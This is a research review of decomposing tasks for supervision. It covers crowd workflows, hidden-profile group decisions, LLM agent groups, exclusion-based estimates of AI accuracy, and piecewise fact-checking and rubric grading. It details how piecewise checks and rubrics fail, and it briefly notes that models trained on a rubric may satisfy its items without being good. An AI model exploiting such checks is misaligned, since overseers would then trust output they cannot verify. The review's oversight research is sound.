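Li, Manns and colleagues tested a longer chain of work in *Dropping the Baton?* (2019). They gave 325 crowd workers pieces of an exercise for intelligence analysts, in which 15 fictional documents contain clues to the target of a bomb attack. Workers first chose the relevant documents, then extracted facts, sorted the facts by possible target, compared the targets and wrote up the answer. All the workers knew the names of the four attackers and the time of the attack.

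Workers rejected two important documents that referred to attackers only by aliases. Another document revealed the aliases, but workers at the next stage did not extract that information. When facts about aliases did reach the stage after that, workers marked them as irrelevant. As with the bolts and holes in the earlier example, a worker had to see both the list of aliases and a document that used one of them to recognize that either was useful.

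Verroios and Bernstein had avoided a milder version of this problem by giving every worker a standard name for each character. That works when the person dividing the task already knows who each character is, but in a mystery a character's identity may be part of the answer.

The errors then spread to later steps. When workers saw one item at a time, they chose seven of the ten relevant documents and two irrelevant ones, and recovered about half of the important facts. Three of the eight possible targets they produced came from irrelevant documents. Some errors disappeared by chance, when later workers found nothing to connect a misleading fact to the attack. None of the groups working from earlier workers' output found the right target, the New York Stock Exchange, but those that saw one or three items at a time named places close to it.

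Giving people more context did not clearly solve the problem. Workers who saw all the items in a stage did not get closer to the answer, but only 13 of them did the main task, compared with 49 who saw three items at a time and 92 who saw one. Li, Manns and colleagues concluded that the best amount of context depended on the task.

Many mistakes had nothing to do with missing context. One worker dismissed the stock exchange because the facts did not mention it often. Another described a cigarette that started a fire in a carpet shop but left out the explosives that firefighters found there. Some typed "good" in the explanation box. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) cites an estimate that about 30% of crowd workers' output is poor, so researchers need some comparison before they blame a failed trial with crowd workers on splitting the task.

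### Where splitting made the work better

The best evidence for splitting comes from Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*. They had 110 people add up receipts, sort lines of text or transcribe recordings. Each person did one kind of task, both whole and in pieces. The whole receipt task was to add ten prices at once, while the split version showed one price at a time to add to a running total. The whole sorting task was to put seven lines in order, while the split version was to compare two at a time.

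People made fewer mistakes in all three kinds of task when the work was split into pieces, but it took longer overall. In the statistical model, the error rate for receipts fell from about 10% to 5%, though the estimate for receipts alone is imprecise. On average, 77% of people preferred working in pieces. Interruptions also seemed to slow them down less, probably because more of them came between pieces.

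These tasks have the properties that film reviews and mysteries lack. The order of any two lines does not depend on the other five. Someone adding the next number needs to know only the running total of the previous ones. The recordings were cut at natural pauses, and people who got a whole recording often stopped and started it themselves. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pieces helped because people could put on the screen what they would otherwise have had to remember.

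However, each person did every piece of their own task. The experiment shows that working in small steps can improve accuracy, but it doesn't test what happens when different people do the steps.

In *Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013), strangers each did part of a task that seems to need an overview. Working for as little as 20 seconds each, they sorted a large collection of items into categories and subcategories. According to Li, Manns and colleagues, the result was 80% to 90% as good as experts' work. An algorithm assembled the categories, so nobody had to see the whole collection. But the researchers had first cut the original texts into smaller items by hand, and the workers on the bomb mystery had no such preparation.

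Skilled workers can also benefit from a plan that divides their work. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) gave designers and programmers a sequence of linked tasks with planned handovers. In figures that Retelny presented, 22 experts in six teams developed a web project from a rough sketch. Teams with the plan needed 13 hours of work on average, while self-managed teams needed almost 24. The sample was very small, and the time saved does not show that the finished projects were better.

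Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, looked more closely at how such teams worked and were less optimistic. The plans helped people coordinate, but they often kept workers from changing course when the job didn't go as the planner had expected. The researchers argued that complex work always needs such changes, so a fixed division into tasks will limit it however well the tasks are designed. Their evidence came from case studies, which can show how a plan gets in the way but not how much it lowers quality.

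## Groups in which each expert holds part of the answer

The workers on the bomb mystery could not talk to one another. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether discussion helps groups combine what their members know, using a task called a hidden profile. Each member of a group gets some of the facts, and each share favours a wrong option, although all the facts together favour the right one.

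*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the design with three people who have to choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better option on these facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First member | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Second member | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
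| Third member | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Whole group | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

Every member would vote for B. Adding up the members' counts also favors B, by 12 to 9, because this counts every fact for B three times. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example about a criminal suspect, in which giving more weight to confident votes also produces the wrong verdict.

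No formula for combining the members' counts would solve this. If all three had known the same three facts for A, they would have reported the same counts, but B would have been the better option. So the members need to share the facts behind their counts.

In the experiment, students in groups of four chose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every student read all the information about the candidates, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the four students together always had his full profile.

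Stasser and Titus had warned the students that others in the group might have different information. Even so, support for A fell slightly during the discussions, from 25% to 20% of students in one version of the divided groups and from 21% to 17% in the other. Seven of the divided groups chose A, and each had at least two members who preferred him before the discussion.

Part of the explanation is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus also expected people to bring up facts that supported their existing choice. After the discussions, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but not significantly more of his bad ones.

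### What helps people pool their facts

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from over 25 years. They found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. "Eight times less likely" could refer to probability or to odds. If fully informed groups are right 80% of the time, divided groups would be right 10% of the time on the first reading and 33% on the second.

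Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report a correlation of 0.56 from a meta-analysis, and a weaker one (0.25) between decision quality and the share of discussion spent on such facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that decision quality depended only on how much of this unshared information the group discussed.

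But mentioning the facts is not always enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about a hiring decision and then a written discussion containing all the facts. People still rarely solved the hidden profiles, apparently because they gave more weight to facts that fitted their first impression. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI facilitator got people to share more information but did not improve their decisions.

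So the order of the discussion matters. In one study that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups that exchanged facts before saying which option they preferred solved the task 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that started with their preferences. Other studies improved decisions by making groups rank all the options, by telling members which subjects each of them knew about, or by including someone who really disagreed. Assigning each member an option to argue for brought out more facts but did not improve the decision. Changing the group's size or making it accountable to outsiders didn't help. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with shared goals and a financial incentive still chose the worse option most of the time.

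A supervisor who consults several specialists about an AI's plan would therefore do well to collect their facts before asking for their verdicts. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because researchers design hidden profiles so that nearly everyone's first impression is wrong. The studies show what groups do in that situation, but not how often it arises.

### Groups of language models

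Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 hidden profiles to groups of AI agents. In one of them, four agents have to choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one thing that the others do not:

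- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is to drive to North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with all the facts. On three of the tasks, groups of people scored 38.5% after discussion, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%.

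Li, Naito and Shirado ran further tests on 18 tasks to find out where the models went wrong. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents succeeded 3.7% of the time, but this rose to 92.6% when each agent had to state everything it knew in its first message. The agents could combine the facts well but hadn't shared them until they were required to. The people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's study, by contrast, had all the facts in front of them and still chose badly.

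Asking the agents to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 47%. A simple procedure that forced them to share worked better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted.

| Model | Free discussion | Structured discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
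| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The effects of other remedies depended on the model. Instructing one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Discussion also helped less in larger groups. It added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although only five tasks used groups of seven.

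GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li, Naito and Shirado kept only the 57 out of 200 that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with one agent's share. The 30.1% is therefore not a typical score for AI teamwork. All 15 models tested are also well behind today's. A stronger model might do better, but among these 15, neither size nor individual reasoning ability reliably predicted how well a group pooled its facts.

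Revealing everything also works only if each agent has just a few sentences to reveal. A human specialist cannot write down everything they know about their field, and may not realise which part of it matters to the others.

### Asking specialists what the answer is not

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking specialists only to rule out answers within their own fields. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues use these exclusions to estimate how often an AI is right, even if no single person could answer the questions.

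Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the right answer. Otherwise, they know the answer in that field is wrong, and they check whether the AI chose it.

The AI's accuracy, A, then follows from how often it chose a ruled-out option:

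1. If the AI is right, it never chooses the ruled-out option, because that option is wrong.
2. If the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with probability 1/(K − 1).
3. The AI is wrong with probability 1 − A, so the overall rate of matches is r = (1 − A)/(K − 1).
4. Rearranging gives A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

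If there are four options and the AI chooses the ruled-out one 5% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. The estimate holds even if the AI makes some mistakes more often than others, because only the exclusions have to be spread evenly across the wrong options.

The estimate measures the AI's average accuracy and gives little information about any one answer. In this example, answers that avoid the ruled-out option are right 89% of the time (0.85 ÷ 0.95), only slightly more often than the 85% for all answers. To settle a single question, a supervisor would need K − 1 specialists to rule out all the wrong options.

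Exclusions also carry less information than right answers, because the formula multiplies any random error in r by K − 1. With n exclusions, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n. With n right answers it would be A(1 − A)/n. To get the same precision, researchers therefore need 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions for every right answer they would otherwise have used:

| Options | AI's accuracy | Exclusions needed to replace one right answer |
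| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 85% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 85% | 10.4 |
| 16 | 85% | 17.5 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 |

The method is practical when there are few options and the AI is usually right, but it requires a great deal of work when there are many options and the AI is usually wrong.

### What the experiments tested

Yin and colleagues tried the estimator on existing tests. On four-option medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, matching the AI's score on the full test. The standard error was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 right answers. On a ten-option general knowledge test, the standard error was 8.0 points, compared with 2.4.

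The method did worst on a task with 16 options, where the AI had to say which industry a Japanese financial report came from. With the original set of only 496 reports, the estimate of the AI's accuracy from exclusions alone was 11%, with a standard error of 16 points, which made it almost useless. With 3,269 reports, the standard error fell to 6 points.

Combining exclusions with some right answers, and giving more weight to the more precise estimate, worked better. On the general tests, the combined estimates differed from the full-test score by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for right answers alone. But the combined method also used more data.

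In another experiment, software searched for good ways to combine several AI calls into one system, using exclusions to score each attempt. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. However, Yin and colleagues tried two scores, how often a system avoided ruled-out options and the accuracy calculated from that rate, and reported whichever did better in validation. On difficult science questions, one search program reached 47.2% with the first score and 42.4% with the second. They attribute the drop to extra noise in the second score. But both scores rank any given set of systems in the same order, so the difference may also be due to chance or to how the program used the numbers.

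No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so the exclusions were all correct and evenly spread. The experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real specialists could supply the exclusions it requires.

### Which questions one field can reject

Yin and colleagues say their method suits problems that are hard to decompose, because it divides the possible answers among specialists instead of dividing the problem. This requires the answers to be separable, which they are not in a hidden profile. In the refuge example, ruling out West City requires knowing about both the river level and the dam, but different agents hold those facts. North Hill, the right option, is the easiest to reject from what the agents know separately.

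Even a small share of mistaken exclusions greatly lowers the AI's estimated accuracy. Suppose that 5% of the exclusions in the four-option example rule out the right answer, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The AI then picks the ruled-out option 9% of the time instead of 5%, and its estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 73%.

If specialists rule out some wrong options more often than others, the estimate of the AI's accuracy can be too high or too low. Suppose every question has one tempting wrong option and two silly ones, and the AI answers 85% of questions correctly and picks the tempting option on the rest. If specialists rule out only silly options, the AI never picks an excluded option and appears to be 100% accurate. If they always rule out the tempting one, the AI picks an excluded option 15% of the time and appears to be 55% accurate.

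Choosing the specialist at random prevents this only if every specialist gives a definite answer. A cautious specialist will say "not sure" most often about tempting options, and if the researchers drop those questions, the AI will look better than it is. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields may overlap. They point to existing methods for some of these problems.

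Whether group members need to combine what they know can depend on a single detail. *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality* describes a hidden profile about a murder with three suspects. There are six clues against each suspect, and three in favour of each of the two innocent ones. If one of the favourable clues were a watertight alibi, whoever held it could clear that suspect without help, but if each only makes guilt less likely, the group has to put them together.

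The table applies the two conditions to several questions. The judgements are rough, and the second example assumes a reliable test for each of the bacteria.

| Question | Can one field reject its own option? | Would exclusions be spread evenly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which industry does this financial report come from? | Usually | Yes, with analysts chosen at random |
| Which of four bacteria caused this infection? | Yes | Yes, with tests chosen at random |
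| Which component of a program contains the bug? | Only if the bug lies within one component | Only if engineers rarely answer "not sure" |
| Which of a patient's three drugs damaged the kidneys? | No, if the harm came from the combination | No, there is no single right option |
| Which candidate has the most good points overall? | No, it takes a comparison of all the candidates | No, specialists would reject the ones that look weak in their field |

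Yin and colleagues give the example of a bug in a product, where engineers confirm that the fault does not come from their part. This works for a crash inside one component, but if two components each work as designed and use different units, both engineers will truthfully say that the fault isn't theirs.

The method would miss this because it asks only one specialist about each question and treats a "no" as an ordinary exclusion. A supervisor could check by sending a small sample of questions to all the specialists. Exactly one should say yes to each. If nobody does, the right answer may involve several fields or be missing from the list. The check can still fail in a hidden profile, where the specialist for the wrong option may say yes while all the others say no.

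## Language models checking texts and answers piece by piece

With language models, researchers can control exactly what each judge sees and run the same check on thousands of texts, whole and in pieces. Early experiments tested whether splitting tasks could help people supervise a model. Later ones measured when splitting makes automated checking more accurate.

### Summarising a book from summaries of its parts

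In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each novel into short passages and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on up to a summary of the whole book. People rated the summaries at each level. To rate a higher-level summary, they read only the summaries it was made from. Each training example would have been over fifty times as expensive if people had read whole books instead.

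Wu and colleagues had people read 40 popular new books in full and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the individual steps that produced them. During training, raters compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, so a summary of earlier summaries could get full marks even if it repeated an error from one of them.

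Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried that the model would miss themes such as growing resentment, which an author may build from details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

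Letting the model look back at the book seems to help. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave Llama 3.1 key passages from the source along with the summaries it had to merge. In a manual check of one novel, the share of correct claims rose from 59% to 73%. These percentages would fit summaries of just 22 claims each, which would make the gain three claims. Using only the passages, without the summaries, lowered the share to 49%. Ou and Lapata suggest that the merged passages may not have fitted together, which could have confused the model.

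Newer systems let the model decide how to split a text. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored long texts outside the model, which wrote code to search them and called itself on selected parts. Across several tests with GPT-5, this method scored a median of 26% higher than repeatedly condensing the text. But more splitting is not always better. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a follow-up with two other models, reports redundant calls, badly formatted output and long delays. These studies measure how well the model does the task, not whether a person could check its work from the pieces.

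### Answering subquestions in isolation

Arithmetic suits splitting well. In early trials by the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 solved 66% of simple nested sums when it worked one step at a time and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 2%. Splitting still helped, but a single wrong step made the final answer wrong. On word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 did little better than guessing, with or without splitting.

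In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked whether splitting a question makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. One question they used was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. A model can split this into one question about each band and then compare the answers.

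Researchers tested three methods on 1,200 questions with an early Claude model. The model either reasoned step by step, wrote and answered subquestions in one conversation, or answered each subquestion in a separate conversation without seeing the original question. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they inserted mistakes into it and counted how often the final answer changed. They also tried prompts that could bias the model, for example by suggesting a wrong answer.

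| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted | Change in accuracy with a biased prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one conversation | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in isolation | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points but gave considerable protection against bias, since a model cannot follow a misleading hint it never sees. Missing context can therefore help a supervisor. The final answer's dependence on the subanswers (middle column) also has a drawback, because it makes a wrong subanswer more likely to produce a wrong final answer.

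### Checking a text one claim at a time

Automated fact-checkers often use a similar method on finished texts:

1. A model splits the text into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone.
3. A search finds evidence for or against each claim.
4. A second model, the checker, judges each claim against its evidence.
5. A formula combines the verdicts, for example by taking the share of claims that have support.

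*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". Out of context, nobody can tell who "she" is. Replacing the pronoun with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because the text is about a Swedish footballer and a search for evidence may find another woman of that name. The checker would then accept a false claim about the footballer because of real evidence about the other woman.

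Gunjal and Durrett had a model add just enough detail to each claim to identify the person, such as "the Swedish footballer". They tested this on 726 claims about people who share their names with others, and counted a verdict as correct only if it relied on evidence about the right person. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.7%. For unsupported claims alone, it rose from 22.4% to 38.8%, so the checker still got most of them wrong.

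Adding too much detail causes a different problem. Suppose a model expands "The album was released in 2018" to say that the album was a compilation. If the evidence confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation, the checker will reject a correct date. Gunjal and Durrett estimated that two common rewriting methods added unnecessary facts that could cause such errors in 1.7% and 9.6% of claims.

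The formula that combines the claims' scores can also hide an error. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) used the harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to low scores, and accepted texts that scored above 0.5. Suppose a text has three true claims that score 0.9 each and a false one that scores 0.1. Its harmonic mean is 0.3, so it fails. If a finer split turns the true part into ten claims that also score 0.9, the mean rises to 0.52 and the text passes, even though it still contains the false claim.

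### True claims that add up to a false account

Checking a text claim by claim can give a misleading result even when every claim is judged correctly. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a model-written biography of Dick Hanley that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure, both named Dick Hanley. The biography scored 100% on a standard claim-by-claim measure, although the man it describes never existed.

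To fix this, Chiang and Lee group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and check each group against a single person's record. This lowered scores by 8% to 16% for models that mixed people up. The method works because Chiang and Lee knew that identity was the link to preserve.

Changing the order of events can be just as misleading. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Moving the outing to the start makes it look as though Amy provoked the violence, even though each event is still reported correctly.

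Zheng and colleagues had a model rearrange the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in this way. They measured how often a checker rated the true account above the false one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. A claim-by-claim checker using GPT-4o-mini succeeded 50.5% of the time, while the same model succeeded 64.2% of the time when it judged the whole text. Both results are poor, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than today's models. But a better model would not help the claim-by-claim checker, because the individual claims are the same in both versions.

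Implied causes raise the same difficulty. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence that readers would take to mean John broke up with Marilyn because of a fight. If he had decided to leave her before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though it fits the facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

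### When splitting helps the checker

Hu and colleagues compared checking whole texts with two ways of splitting them. One keeps only claims that evidence could settle, and the other splits as finely as possible. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of checking.

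| Text | Checker | Whole text | Only claims that evidence could settle | Finest split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Longer answers by ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Longer answers by ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

The largest gain is about two points, and the largest loss is nine. Splitting tended to help checkers that did badly on the whole text and to hurt those that did well.

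Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but every split and every search can introduce an error. As an invented example, suppose a weak checker is right about 70% of whole texts and 90% of pieces, while a strong one is right about 90% and 95%. Suppose also that search errors spoil 5% of whole-text checks, and that splitting and search errors together spoil 15% of checks of split texts. Splitting then raises the weak checker's accuracy from 66.5% to 76.5% but lowers the strong one's from 85.5% to 80.8%. Hu and colleagues did not measure splitting and search errors separately.

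Their test of different text lengths fits this explanation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for single sentences fell from 0.94 when they were left whole to 0.85 when they were split into nine pieces. The score for nine-sentence texts rose from 0.62 when they were left whole to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Other studies also found little benefit for strong checkers. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported a 31.6% improvement from splitting claims about numbers. But in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), where models had more computation to reason about such claims, splitting lowered performance because some subquestions distracted them from the main point. Generating several lines of reasoning already covered the different aspects of a claim, so splitting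 added little.

Checking a text piece by piece can fail even when the text is split well. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found faults in the splitting of 11 out of 120 passages. Most were minor, and correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120. This check suggests that the splitting step worked well, but it doesn't test whether well-formed claims can mislead when taken together.

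The evidence given to the checker may matter more. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims. Splitting helped significantly only when each subclaim came with evidence that people had selected for it. When the checker received the same evidence for every subclaim, splitting did not improve results and often made them worse.

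This partly explains why earlier studies disagreed, but someone still has to do the hard work of matching the evidence to the subclaims. The people who did the matching had read articles about the whole rumour, and a supervisor with a new problem may have nobody who can do it. Akhter and colleagues also found that a checker did less damage by marking a subclaim as uncertain than by giving a confident wrong verdict.

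### Grading by rubric

Developers also use split judgements to train models. In grading by rubric, a judge scores an answer on separate criteria, such as whether it names the right diagnosis or warns about side effects. A formula combines these scores into a single reward. This resembles the plan of Leike and colleagues to rate a novel's plot, grammar and characters separately and, as in their plan, the criteria must cover everything important.

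A rubric's total score matches an expert's overall judgement only if the criteria can be judged separately and the scoring formula weights them as the expert would. For example, a rubric that gives one point for treating each of a patient's conditions would give full marks to three drugs that each treat one condition but together can damage the kidneys.

Experiments on summaries offer indirect evidence about how well separate scores recover an overall judgement. Ou and Lapata used two automatic scores based on comparing small parts of a summary with the source. Across 194 novels, both scores were higher on average for summaries built only from extracted passages than for those built from passages and earlier summaries. In a manual check of one novel, however, the second method did better, with 73% of claims correct against 49% for the first. One novel is not enough to establish which ranking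 is right overall, but the second method also did better on a score based on comparing each summary's facts with those in an expert's summary (45.6 against 23.5).

Training a model on either of the first two scores could have pushed it towards the worse method. To test a rubric directly, researchers could ask experts to rank whole answers without seeing the rubric, then compare those rankings with the rubric's totals. The test should include answers from models trained on that rubric, because these are the most likely to satisfy its items without being good.

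### Finer criteria and a final check

Finer criteria help when an important fact is missing from the list, but not when splitting the answer loses a relationship between facts. In the test with rearranged events, the checker that split texts most finely did worse than two that judged whole sentences (50.5% against about 56%). Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checker that accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

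Adding a criterion for the relationship itself works better. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares the order of events in the text with the order in the source. It scored 65.3%, far above the 50.5% for checking claims alone but only one point above the same model judging the whole text. Hu and colleagues had a model review its own split and correct any errors. On the longer ChatGPT answers, this raised the score for the finest split from 57.9% to 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for judging the whole text. In both cases, most of the improvement only offset the drop caused by splitting.

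The order-checking method was right only 57.9% of the time on the subtlest false accounts, partly because of its scoring formula. The formula multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order. About a tenth of the pairs of events in these accounts were in the wrong order, so an account with otherwise correct events can still score about 0.9. A single mistake in checking a true account could then rank it below the false one.

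A rubric that adds up points has the same weakness. Suppose it has ten items worth one point each, and one of them is whether the answer as a whole is safe. A dangerous answer that satisfies the other nine scores 9, while a safe answer that misses two minor items scores 8. Making the safety item a veto fixes this, but the result then depends on a judge who can assess the whole answer.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes a final check of this kind for fact-checking. The method uses the pieces to find evidence, then tests whether that evidence supports the full claim. This keeps the practical benefits of splitting without relying on separate verdicts on the pieces. It does not solve the problem of half-truths, where the available evidence supports the claim but a missing fact would overturn it.

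When the pieces are related by arithmetic, a computer can do the final check. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that takes figures from company filings and uses a logic program to test financial claims against them. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

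## Dividing one task among several AI agents

Trials with teams of AI agents can isolate the effect of dividing a task better than most trials with people. Researchers can give every agent the same goal, control exactly what each one sees, and compare the team with a single copy of the same model doing the whole task. A company can rarely do this because its employees have their own goals, hear things from colleagues, and do each project only once.

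Most of these trials measure how well agents do the work, not how well it can be checked. But some coding trials also test each agent's part separately, and those results are relevant to checking.

### How errors add up in a chain

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). With 100 steps, it succeeds about 13% of the time.

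Checking each step and redoing the rejected ones can help a lot. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, gives a rule for how much, though he tested it only in simulation. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a step is right by the share of right steps the check accepts, divided by the share of wrong steps it accepts. Suppose a check accepts 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones:

1. Before the check, the odds that a step is right are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1.
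2. Passing the check multiplies them by 95/10, or 9.5, which gives about 465 to 1.
3. A chain of 20 such steps succeeds 96% of the time.

Suppose that half of the mistakes are mismatches between steps, such as the use of different units. A check that covers one step at a time will accept steps with these mistakes as often as correct ones. The chain then succeeds only 80% of the time. Even if the check caught all the other mistakes, the chain would succeed only 82% of the time.

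### A million steps without a mistake

The MAKER system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* shows how long a chain of steps can be when the steps are separable. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

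Each agent received the current arrangement of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and replied with only the next move and the new arrangement. MAKER kept asking agents for the same step until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted. It did not check replies against the rules.

If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a chain without voting would contain about a thousand mistakes. With voting, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 99.9% if the errors are independent. The errors here were nearly independent. When the model attempted 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times.

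Voting lowers accuracy on a step that most agents get wrong. If 60% of replies give the same wrong answer, a single reply is right 40% of the time, but the winning answer is right only 23% of the time. MAKER's agents came close to this problem on one step, which took 18 rounds to settle.

Three features of the puzzle made each step separable. First, the arrangement of the disks contains everything that still matters about the earlier moves. Second, the strategy leaves exactly one correct move from each arrangement on the path, so agents can judge a move without looking ahead. Third, a program can count the votes by checking which replies match exactly.

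The second feature depends on the strategy that the researchers put in every prompt. Without it, an agent could still tell whether a move was legal, but would have to think about the whole puzzle to tell whether the move was good. The strategy is well known, so supplying it was easy. For a new research problem, finding a strategy like this may be most of the work.

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, found similar conditions in software for editing 3D scenes. An ordinary program handled the parts of each request that had a computable answer, such as finding the objects the request referred to. This worked because every object had a name, the program could list them all, and each operation either worked fully or failed cleanly. Eight of the nine models, from a tiny one to Claude Fable 5.1, then each scored 91% on finding the objects. Scores for naming an unlabelled object, which the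 program could not do, still ranged from 67% to 100%.

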